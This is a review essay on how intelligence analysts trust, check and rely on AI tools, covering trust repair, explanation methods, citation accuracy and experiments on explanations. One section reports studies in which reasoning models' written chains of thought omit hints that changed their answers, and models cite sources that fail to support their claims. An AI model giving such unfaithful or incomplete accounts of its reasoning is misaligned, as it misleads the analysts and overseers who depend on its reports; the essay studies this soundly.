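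Trust usually drops after a fault and recovers if the tool then works properly, but some people never use the tool again. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* summarises research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an AI make mistakes prefer human judgement even when the AI does better on average. One intelligence user in Dorton and Stanley's collection abandoned a search tool because it returned too many results, many of them irrelevant.

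Lower trust then affects how people treat later outputs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared users' last reported trust with what they did next. Users with low trust rejected more correct advice (correlations of −0.74 to −0.90, depending on the task), and those with high trust accepted more wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations are high partly because they are based on averages for each level of trust, which smooths out differences between individual decisions. Still, they imply that a single bad mistake can lead an analyst to reject good outputs for some time afterwards.

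An early mistake can reasonably reduce an analyst's trust more than a late one, because she has seen fewer correct outputs to weigh against it. Suppose she starts as confident as if she had seen 19 correct outputs out of 20, or 95 per cent. If the next output is wrong, her estimate falls to 19 out of 21, or 90 per cent. If the same mistake comes after another 180 correct outputs, her estimate falls only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent. The order should not matter once she has seen all the outputs, but in practice it can, because an analyst who stops using the tool after an early mistake never sees the 180 correct outputs that would have changed her mind. An obvious mistake can damage trust at any stage, since it may persuade her that the tool cannot do the job at all.

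Trust seems easier to repair when people can find the cause of a failure. A drone operator told Dorton and Stanley that the first step is to work out whether hardware or software failed. If nobody knows which part broke, he said, "even if it's working… trust doesn't come back". Military users of another tool gained trust because they could shout across the hallway and get a fix quickly. A third team that had lost trust in its tool checked every line of input data before each run, which protected the results but took a lot of work. Explaining the error may also help.

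*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Siegling in which people lost less trust after a failure if the AI had disclosed its uncertainty. They also became more aware of the system's limitations. Disclosing uncertainty seems a better way to repair trust than reassurance, provided the AI signals uncertainty where it is more likely to be wrong.

Much less is known about how analysts react to mistakes by language models. Dreslin and Baweja, who work at a US government laboratory, planned to show analysts outputs from such models with the uncertainty stated, but as of July 2025 they had not run the study. They note that users cannot simply mark a complex model's output as right or wrong. A summary may get every fact right but leave out the one that mattered. People thought Honeycutt and colleagues' text classifier, which was far simpler than a language model, was improving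 even though its error rate stayed the same. If analysts react to fluent summaries in the same way, they will lose too little trust after errors, whereas users of an image detector tend to lose too much.

### Buoyant trust and new models

Dorton and Harper found that intelligence professionals' trust in a tool could recover by itself, which they called buoyant trust. In some cases, people had assumed without evidence that the developers had improved the AI. Dorton and Stanley warn that such users may come to trust a tool too much or misuse it.

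This assumption was poor for many older systems. One network management tool in Dorton and Stanley's interviews had been in use since the 1980s, and a model that nobody updates is more likely to get worse as the world changes. The assumption is more reasonable now, because suppliers replace language models every few months, usually with better ones. But even if the new model is better on average, an analyst needs to know whether the developers heard about the failure she saw, changed something to prevent it and tested the result on material like hers. Some users have no way even to report a problem. One who wanted changes to a tool could only commiserate with people in his own branch.

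A more accurate model can make an analyst's work worse for a while. Suppose the old model mistranslates 100 of every 1,000 documents, and the analyst has learned which kinds it gets wrong and checks them all, so no translation errors reach her assessments. The new model mistranslates only 50, but 30 of those are documents the old model translated correctly. If she keeps checking the same 100, she catches 20 errors and misses 30, even though the tool's error rate has halved.

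Drone pilots who spoke to Dorton and Stanley were more cautious. They said they would reset their trust after a software update, however many times they had flown the old version. If the analyst did the same, she would go back to checking documents she had stopped checking, for long enough to find the new weak spots. She can only do this if someone tells her the model has changed.

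## What do analysts need an AI tool to explain?

Analysts have to defend their judgements, including anything a tool contributed, to people who did not see them reach those judgements. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), interviewed six experienced analysts in UK defence intelligence about a piece of work they remembered well. One described making a colleague play devil's advocate and reviewing anything the assessment's author could not justify. Another kept a trail back to the source reports so that the assessment could be explained if someone asked about it "a month later, or 3 years later".

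Suppose a tool reads several hundred reports and concludes that the missile unit will probably move within the month. Her reviewers are likely to ask about:

- sources: which reports does the conclusion rest on, and how good are they?
- assumptions: does it depend on, say, fuel deliveries always coming before a move?
- alternatives: could the same activity be an exercise?
- confidence: how likely is the move, and how strong is the evidence?
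- limits: what could the tool not see, such as a base that was under cloud all week?

She can answer all of these questions without knowing how a neural network works, but she needs more than a single score. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model's output may combine sources of varying reliability. If she sees only the combined result, she can't tell whether it depends on a trusted agent or on gossip.

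### What analysts asked for

*Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) asked four analysts, each with more than ten years of operational experience, what they would need to understand about a chatbot that searches police records. The researchers wrote the chatbot's answers by hand. In one example, the user asks whether any suspects are connected to a man called James White. The chatbot names two, describes an assault in which White was the victim and they were the suspects, and adds a score of 0.92. A longer version of the answer explains that the chatbot looked only for the shortest path between people and ignored more complex connections.

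All four analysts wanted the chatbot to justify its answers with the underlying data and to let them verify how it had searched. None asked how the software classified their questions, except to learn how to phrase them. The chatbot's score measured how well the software had matched a question to a type it could handle, but the analysts thought it described the data. If an analyst had reported a score of 92 per cent as a 92 per cent chance that the men were connected, that probability would have had no basis.

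Analysts most need to know how a tool searched when it finds nothing. Hepenstal and colleagues give the example of an analyst who asks whether two people are linked and gets the reply "No link found." If the tool checks only direct links, it will give this reply even when both people phone the same third person, and the analyst may drop a good lead. One sentence explaining what the tool searched for would prevent this.

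Only four people took part, they were reacting to a script, and a single researcher sorted their comments into themes. They also wanted reproducible steps partly because they had to justify their work in court, though the defence analysts kept audit trails without expecting a trial. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) later tested whether analysts understood a working version better when they could see its methods.

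### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the pieces of information that went into it. One way to do this uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Suppose a detector gives a site 80 points out of 100 for containing a launcher, based on the shape of a vehicle and some fresh tracks. With neither clue the score would be 10, with the shape alone 40, and with the tracks alone 20. What each clue adds depends on whether the other is already there, so the method tries both orders and takes the average:

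| Order | Points added by shape | Points added by tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then tracks | 30 | 40 |
| Tracks, then shape | 60 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 45 | 25 |

The two values add up to 70, the full rise from 10 to 80. Ten clues can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the values for larger problems.

Attribution shows the analyst what drove the score. If most of the credit went to a caption printed on the photograph, she would have good reason to ignore the flag. But attribution can't show her whether the tracks are real or whether the site deserves 80 points. The attribution values also depend on what the developers substitute for a missing clue, and she will rarely hear about that choice.

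A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, without the tracks, the score would have been 40 and the detector would not have raised an alert. Analysts already face a similar question about what evidence would change their minds. However, the explanation describes only the detector's behaviour. Even without tracks, the neighbouring army might have moved its launchers along a paved road.

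Some tools show similar past cases. If the tool finds three earlier military build-ups at the same base, the analyst can see what it is comparing the present one to. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest showing which details made an old report similar, so that the analyst can judge whether those details matter. She still has to look for differences, because three build-ups that turned out to be exercises are poor evidence about a fourth if the army has called up its reservists this time. She should also ask for similar cases that ended in a real deployment, because a tool that returns only the closest matches may leave them out.

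Links to source passages let an analyst see where a claim came from, which an auditable assessment requires. They don't show how reliable the source is, what the tool read and left out, or whether two sources are independent. For example, two reports of a planned move may come from one agent whose story reached two agencies.

Access to the raw data lets an analyst check whether she would have reached the same conclusion. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites researchers who recommend showing people the data a system has taken into account so they can better understand its limits and biases. This works for an imagery analyst looking at a photograph, but an all-source analyst may lack the skill or clearance to use the raw data, and reading several hundred reports to check one sentence is impractical.

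System transparency is general information about a tool, covering what data it learned from, how its developers tested it, and where it tends to fail. It helps an analyst decide whether to use the launcher detector on forests, but it does not explain why the detector flagged a particular truck.

### Explanations for different people

*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (Knack, Carter and Babuta, 2022), an Alan Turing Institute report, found that technical explanations of machine learning tend to focus on mathematics. According to the news site UKAuthority, the report recommended tailoring explanations to the user's expertise, because data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies need different ones. An engineer repairing the launcher detector may want attribution values for thousands of pixels. The analyst wants to know whether the detector has mistaken a logging truck for a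 launcher, and an oversight body may care more about whether the agency was allowed to use the data. The report also urged agencies to involve analysts in testing prototypes and to offer them help from data scientists.

Unfamiliar mathematics may also reduce trust directly. The National Academies suggest that people give credit to an explanation that uses the terms and concepts of their own field, whatever its content. This is a reason to write explanations in analysts' language, but it also means analysts could trust a bad explanation because it uses familiar terms.

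*Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (Beer, Mindlin et al., 2025) reports how four police analysts in Germany, who receive weekly predictions of where burglaries are likely, responded to a tool that explained such predictions with feature attribution, counterfactuals and other methods. They had a generally good impression of the tool but complained about its scientific language, and some struggled with the counterfactuals. The factors it listed were mostly statistics about the number and timing of past offences nearby. One analyst said an understandable reason would be that the residents of an area had little money and no watches worth stealing.

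That reason is clear, but it would have been false for a prediction based on past offences. The tool's own explanations were also indirect, because the researchers had no access to the police's model. They trained a substitute on the model's past outputs and explained that instead. In some regions the substitute identified only a quarter of the areas at risk, so its reasons may have differed from the original's. Beer and colleagues considered it good enough for studying how analysts react, which is reasonable, but an analyst who had to defend a real prediction would need to know that the explanation came from a substitute.

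For ministers and senior officials, Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach, in which the assessment itself makes sense to a non-technical reader and details of the system's performance and limitations are available on request. They also found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-based findings when evidence from other, interpretable sources supported them. An analyst may therefore persuade a minister more effectively by citing independent evidence, such as an intercept, than by explaining the tool.

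### Do a model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer?

Language models can write reasons in whatever style the reader prefers, which seems to solve the problem of technical language. But it is hard to know whether those reasons had anything to do with the answer. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what produced the output.

Some early systems, such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied written rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules they had used. The National Academies note that such traces helped people understand and trust the systems, though they could be far longer than anyone wanted to read. A language model has no comparable list. It produces text piece by piece, and if someone asks it to justify an answer, it produces more text that fits the request. Newer "reasoning" models write out their working, called a chain of thought,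 before they answer. This working can shape the answer because the model builds on it, but it may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

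How often a model acknowledges a hint varies greatly with the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. It also cites work showing that three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that work covered only one kind of hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how the scores also change with the classifier, the procedure that decides whether a chain of thought counts as faithful. An analyst therefore cannot rely on any single percentage to judge how far to believe the reasons a model gives.

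An analyst can accidentally suggest an answer in her question. For example, she might mention that her head of desk expects the launchers to move, then ask for an assessment. The model concludes that they will move and cites fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. If the head of desk's opinion changed the model's conclusion, she may take the answer as independent support for that opinion when it partly repeats it. She could check by asking again in a fresh session, either leaving out the opinion or stating the opposite one.

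She can also use a method that *Lie to Me* attributes to Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. If she tells the model that the fuel deliveries never happened and its conclusion stays the same, the deliveries probably had little influence on it. She would need to repeat the test a few times, because a model's answers can vary between runs even with the same input.

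Written reasons can still be useful. Von Arx and Deng, of the evaluation group METR, argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful by these tests. A model can use a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out the steps, and those steps then show a good deal about how it reached its answer. An argument can also be sound wherever it came from. If the fuel deliveries are real and do point to a move, the analyst can use them in her own case, but she can't tell a reviewer that they were the reason for the model's conclusion.

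Users often see only an AI tool's final answer or a summary of its working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the working and the answer diverge. If the working mentions a doubtful source and the answer does not, an analyst who reads only the answer will miss the warning.

### Does the cited source support the claim?

Citations are easier to verify than reasons, because the analyst can open the source and read it. A model may still cite a document that doesn't exist, although a tool that links only to documents in an agency's own database can prevent this. More often, the document is real and on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim. For example, a report that a brigade commander asked about fuel supplies does not establish that the brigade is preparing to move. A reader who skims the report and sees the right brigade and the word "fuel" may well accept the citation.

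In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models cite sources that do not support their answers to health questions. They split the answers of seven models into statements and checked each against the source it cited. Even when GPT-4o used web search, its sources failed to support about 30 per cent of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and current models are much more capable, so its error rate is a poor estimate of theirs. The sources were also public web pages rather than intelligence reports, which often contain caveats that a summary could omit.

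Better citations may make spot checks less useful. Suppose a draft has 20 citations and 6 of them fail. An analyst who checks 5 at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one, and would then know to check the rest. If a better model leaves only one bad citation, she has a 25 per cent chance of finding it with the same check. She would do better to read in full the citations that her main judgement depends on.

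### Can AI meet the analytic standards?

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, considered what a generative tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203. One standard requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and the other requires them to analyse alternatives.

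To meet the first of these standards, McMahon argues, a tool must cite its source documents so that the analyst can recreate the finding, and mark which words come directly from them. It must also be able to report facts without characterising them. He imagines a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drives through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" has added a judgement to the facts. It may suggest that the driver was trying to shake off surveillance, but it should present that as an interpretation and cite a source on what such behaviour looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool's conclusions should change. To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool must offer a plausible rival explanation and show why the evidence for it is weaker.

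McMahon thought AI tools might well be able to do all this, but he reported no test. The formatting he asked for is no longer much of an obstacle, because current models can follow a template that separates facts, assumptions and judgements, and can write an alternative for every conclusion. The CIA's planned assistants, which would compare drafts with tradecraft standards, could probably also catch a missing section.

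Other parts of his list are harder to satisfy. A model may give a different answer when an analyst repeats her question, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version she used by the time a reviewer asks about it. She can retrace the work only if someone has saved the model's version, her instructions, the documents it used and its output. The research on planted hints also casts doubt on the assumptions section, since a model can list reasonable assumptions and omit the one that changed its answer. If the model writes an alternative after reaching its conclusion, it may include that alternative only to reject it. The analyst would get a fairer account of the case for an exercise by asking for it in a separate session, before asking which explanation is likelier.

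McMahon proposed making analysts responsible by adding a passage to Directive 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Under such a rule, a tool would have to give analysts enough evidence to build their own case, but it would not have to explain itself perfectly.

He concedes that an analyst may not know when AI helped produce her source material. If translation software changed "may move" to "will move" in a report before it reached her, she could cite the report accurately and explain all her reasoning, but still be unable to explain the error.

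## Do explanations improve judgement or only raise trust?

People usually trust a tool more when it explains its output. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. In simulated loan approvals, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that average trust ratings rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive explanations. Higher trust is only useful if the tool is trustworthy, and researchers disagree about whether explanations help people judge whether it is.

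There is experimental evidence for two views of how explanations affect judgement. The hopeful view is that an explanation lets an expert compare the tool's reasons with what she already knows, so she can follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The sceptical view is that an explanation makes any output look better supported, so she accepts more of the right outputs and more of the wrong ones.

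### Better judgement or more agreement?

The two are easy to confuse, because agreeing more often with a good tool also produces more correct decisions. Suppose the launcher detector raises 100 flags, 80 of them right. Without explanations, the analyst accepts 70 per cent of the right flags and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations then make her ten percentage points more likely to accept any flag, right or wrong:

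| | Right flags accepted (of 80) | Wrong flags accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 8 | 68 |
| With explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |

She makes six more correct decisions, but she is no better at telling a launcher from a logging truck, and she wrongly includes two more trucks in her assessment. If half the flags had been wrong, she would have made 65 correct decisions out of 100 both before and after the same change. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make it look as if explanations improved people's judgement when they only made people more willing to accept the system's outputs. The useful experiments report separately how people responded to right and wrong outputs.

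### Experiments with analysts

Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, came closest to a test on real intelligence work. They recruited ten operational analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service, each with at least three years' experience. The analysts investigated an illegal gun sale by putting questions to Pan, a working version of the chatbot for police records. They had to work out who probably owned the unidentified phone used to send the text message "I'll buy the gun".

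All ten analysts could see a graph of the data behind each answer. Five could also read a description of what each search was looking for and where it stopped, which is system transparency rather than an explanation of one output. One of these five assumed that if Pan found no path between two people, none existed, but then read that Pan searched only three links out and planned later questions around that limit. All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood how Pan searched. One thought that a question about "connections" would return every indirect link, and so discounted an important suspect.

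The group with transparency misunderstood the system less often (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times). They also had fewer pauses of more than three minutes (p = 0.009) and settled on a hypothesis sooner. However, all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the two groups understood the case about equally well. The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning that they counted only differences in the direction the researchers expected. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and a third result, that the transparency group showed more understanding of the system, would no longer be significant (p = 0.084 instead of 0.042). The experiment also used only one scenario, and because of the pandemic the analysts asked their questions over video while a researcher operated the tool.

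Pan's answers were incomplete rather than false, so the exercise tested whether analysts knew the tool's limits, not whether they could catch an error. The paper reports no measure of trust.

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) studied larger groups for the US National Intelligence University. In one experiment, people with a background in imagery analysis counted the four-door cars in four blurry satellite pictures, with a suggested count from an AI tool. Half saw only the suggestion. The other half saw a table of statistics for six models, worked out which model fitted best, and used that model's count as the suggestion. Hood called the second condition "high explainability". Of the 75 people recruited, 47 finished. Those with the table were off by 3.9 cars on average and those without it by 6.1 (p = 0.03).

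It is hard to see how the table could have helped anyone judge the tool. It had nothing to do with which shapes in the picture were cars, and Hood had generated each suggestion at random around the true count. People with the table also stayed no closer to the suggestions than the others did. Perhaps working through the statistics made them count more carefully, although Hood found no difference in engagement between the groups. Those who saw only the suggestion believed they had relied on the tool more, which they had not. (The summary at the front of the monograph has this finding the wrong way round.)

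Hood's next experiment asked 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to count the errors in passages of text. Half could choose between the simple format and the table, and about two-thirds of them chose the simple one. People who had a choice, whichever format they picked, did as well as those assigned the table. Choice had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, so it mainly helped people who would otherwise have had to use the simple format. It had a much larger effect on engagement, with 89 per cent of those who had a choice finishing the task, compared with 45 per cent of those who did not.

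That gap is good news for managers who want people to use a tool, but it weakens the comparison of accuracy. Only 28 people remained in one group, against 55 in the other, and those who gave up may have differed from those who stayed. The average numbers of errors for the two formats, 3.30 and 3.90, and their standard deviations are also identical to those reported for self-rated reliance, so one set appears to have been copied by mistake.

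The way a recommendation is presented can affect whether people accept it, even when the presentation adds no reasons. In another pair of experiments, Hood had online volunteers play film executives who judged from a film's poster whether to produce it. Some practised with recommendations in words ("likely to do well") and then received percentages, or the reverse. Volunteers whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more recommendations after the switch, while those who felt expert were less affected.

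### An explanation that hardly anyone opened

Explanations do nothing if analysts don't look at them. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a 2022 pilot with a team of 11 cybersecurity analysts, who decide whether automated alerts are real attacks. The researchers added a feature attribution tool, which ranked the features that led a classifier to label a file malicious or benign, and logged what the analysts clicked on.

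Over 79 days, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the new explanation in two of the eight cases after its launch, and an older version in two of the nine cases before it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues reported that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but two cases were too few to detect an improvement. The pilot also could not show an effect on trust, because only one analyst answered the survey.

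Analysts ignored the explanation tool for several reasons. It was behind a fold-out menu in a separate program from the one where they recorded their decisions, and some had missed the training. They already trusted the classifier, which was only one of several detectors that often gave conflicting results. Inspecting the suspicious file was quicker than finding out why one detector had flagged it. An all-source analyst with 20 reports and one AI flag to consider may well make the same choice.

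Three people who maintained the models were more interested, because their job included finding out why a model had gone wrong. They all complained that the tool did not show how confident the model was.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can improve experts' judgement comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In both, all participants saw the same AI score for each image, and half also saw a heatmap colouring the areas that contributed most to the score.

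At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Workers who saw only the AI tool's score had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good boards and on defective ones) of 88.6 per cent. Those who also saw heatmaps reached 96.3 per cent, slightly better than the tool's own 95.6. They accepted more of the tool's correct outputs (98.6 per cent against 93.5) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9 against 86.4). This supports the view that explanations improve judgement, because heatmaps that only raised trust could not have led workers to overrule more wrong outputs.

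The second experiment had 113 American radiologists look for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose again, from 79.1 per cent without heatmaps to 83.8 per cent with them, but for a different reason. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more correct outputs (82.1 per cent against 72.4) and overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8 against 57.7). Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The published figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported lesions in about 32 per cent of these X-rays without heatmaps and about 23 per cent with them. That reduction would spare some patients an unnecessary scan, but the pattern resembles that of the analyst who agreed more with a detector that was usually right.

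Both results on wrong outputs are less solid than the number of participants suggests. The tool's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so a few unusual images could have determined how often people caught its mistakes.

The difference probably arose because the factory workers could easily check what the heatmap highlighted. They also had a photograph of a faultless board, so they could compare the coloured spot with it and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a coloured patch of lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and the colour may encourage her to think it is. An imagery analyst would be in the factory worker's position when a heatmap highlights a logging truck in plain view, but closer to the radiologist's when it highlights a shape under netting.

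### The average effect is small

Results as good as the factory's are unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks, in which each case has a right answer. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09. With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who had explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person who had only the advice about 52 or 53 times in 100.

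Even this estimate may be too high. The difference was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The form of explanation had no clear effect. The difference was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, all with wide margins of error. Five unusual results among the 68 comparisons caused most of the variation between studies, but the average hardly changed when Haag removed them.

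Because the average effect is near zero, a developer should not assume that explanations will help, though they may still do so in some cases. Haag suggests that success depends on how well an explanation fits the task. This is plausible given the contrast between the circuit-board and lung results, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit. It also included no open-ended judgements, such as an all-source analyst's assessment of a president's intentions. Evidence on those judgements, and on explanations in fluent prose, has to come from other sources.

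### When a language model writes the explanation

Recent experiments have tested how people respond when a language model explains its answers, including wrong ones. Most of these experiments studied members of the public rather than analysts.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All saw predictions by the model GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70 to 75 per cent of cases. Some also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. None of the explanations changed people's accuracy. Neutral ones made people follow the model significantly more often, and this increase came at least as much from its wrong predictions as from its right ones. The extremely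 persuasive language seems to have been too strong, since it did not significantly increase reliance but did slow people down.

In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overruling wrong advice). The improvement was 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 when it broke its advice into parts. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

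Other researchers have compared different kinds of text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, and the problems were too difficult for most participants to solve themselves. There were five groups of 25 people. Their results work out roughly as follows:

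| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations mostly persuaded them. The full reasoning did better than this suggests, raising acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so gaps of six or seven points in the last column could easily be due to chance. The clearest practical difference is in how many wrong answers people accepted. Arguments on both sides would best suit an analyst for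 whom wrongly reporting a launcher is worse than missing one, though people who saw them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

People also overlook flaws in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's moral verdict on a pictured situation, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the researchers had planted a contradiction, 69 per cent reported an error, compared with 66 per cent when they had planted an invented detail and only 39 per cent when they had removed an important step. About 16 per cent reported errors in sound reasoning, so some of that 39 per cent were probably guessing. Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" made people report fewer errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the model. Their trust mostly tracked whether they agreed with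 the verdict (correlation 0.82).

These results are worrying for analysts who rely on AI summaries. An analyst who already expects the launchers to move is the least likely to examine a model's argument that they will. Park and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for errors, so an analyst skimming a draft at the end of the day may catch fewer.

Results like these may not carry over to every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the effectiveness of AI support depends on the task, and that different decisions may need different kinds of support. It probably matters whether readers have the information they need to test an explanation. A logic puzzle has everything on the page, so a reader who is told that an answer contradicts the second sentence can check that sentence. Readers can't check a prediction about whether a stranger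 will pass a course in this way.

Some of these experiments used models that are now old. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those from newer models and expected little change in how people would respond. Newer models are wrong less often, so accepting all their answers does less harm. But their remaining errors may come with better arguments, and people who have seen a long run of correct answers have less reason to look for errors.

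### What separates success from failure?

Explanations seem to improve judgement most when they point people to something they can check independently. Suppose a model predicts that a missile unit will move and gives fuel deliveries as the reason. The analyst can read the delivery reports and may find that the fuel went to another base. If the reason is "a pattern of activity consistent with deployment", she has nothing to look up, but the phrase may still reassure her.

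Analysts cannot identify information that a tool left out of its analysis by checking its stated reasons. The descriptions in Pan helped more with this than a longer explanation could have, because analysts who knew that a search stopped after three links also knew what might be missing from its answer and could ask another question. System transparency may therefore protect better against omissions, while explanations of individual outputs may protect better against false claims.

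Expertise does not reliably help people use explanations. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with untrained people online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7. The photograph of a good board apparently gave them most of the knowledge they needed. The radiologists, who averaged more than 13 years in the job, still accepted about half of the wrong outputs. In Palod and colleagues' study, the model's reasoning helped people most when they were familiar with a problem, and arguments for and against helped most when people doubted they could solve it. In the loan study, explanations changed novices' trust the most, while experts' trust matched the tool's quality more closely. The benefit of an explanation probably depends on whether a person knows enough to test the particular reason given. An analyst who is an expert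 on a neighbouring country's army may not know enough to test a table of model statistics.

The effort of reading an explanation also matters, but it does not fully explain the results. The heatmaps added almost no time, as workers spent about five seconds on a board and radiologists about ten on an X-ray, with or without them. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six decision aids among 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetics, and estimated how much information each aid gave them to process. Showing the AI's confidence gave people among the least to process and improved accuracy, while questions from the AI, meant to make people reflect, gave them the most and did not improve it. But a chart of past performance gave people as little to process as the confidence levels and had a weaker effect. Only 18 people used each aid, and the paper is inconsistent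 about whether text or pictures helped.

An AI's answer can also mislead people when it comes without an explanation, so removing explanations would not prevent this kind of overreliance. Chen and colleagues first showed people the AI's suggestion alone, before adding any of these aids. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had answered correctly by themselves switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases.

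Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, because analysts have less time to check the reasons a system gives. None of these experiments compared short and long deadlines, so this is still a guess. In the cybersecurity pilot, Nyre-Yu and colleagues expected time pressure to matter, but found that it mattered less than the analysts' routine, which had never included checking a detector's reasons.

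## What makes an AI tool useful enough to depend on?

An AI tool can be accurate and easy to understand and still not be worth an analyst's time. The cybersecurity analysts at Sandia rarely opened the new explanations, partly because inspecting the suspicious file was quicker. Dorton and Harper found that perceived utility, an analyst's judgement that a tool helps with her work, was among the main reasons intelligence professionals gave for gaining or losing trust. It depends on what the tool adds and how much extra work it creates.

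### The technology acceptance model

Researchers often study perceived utility with the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, two beliefs predict whether people intend to use a system, and that intention predicts whether they actually use it. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system will improve their work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it will take little effort. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because people tend to find an easier system more useful.

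The model dates from a time when software mostly stored and displayed information and people did the reasoning. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Adoption Intention* that it is incomplete for software that draws its own conclusions, because a person can adopt such a system and still make poor decisions, either by accepting everything it produces or by ignoring it. They added trust to the model and surveyed 250 business professionals in Vietnam who used dashboards and reports but did not build them.

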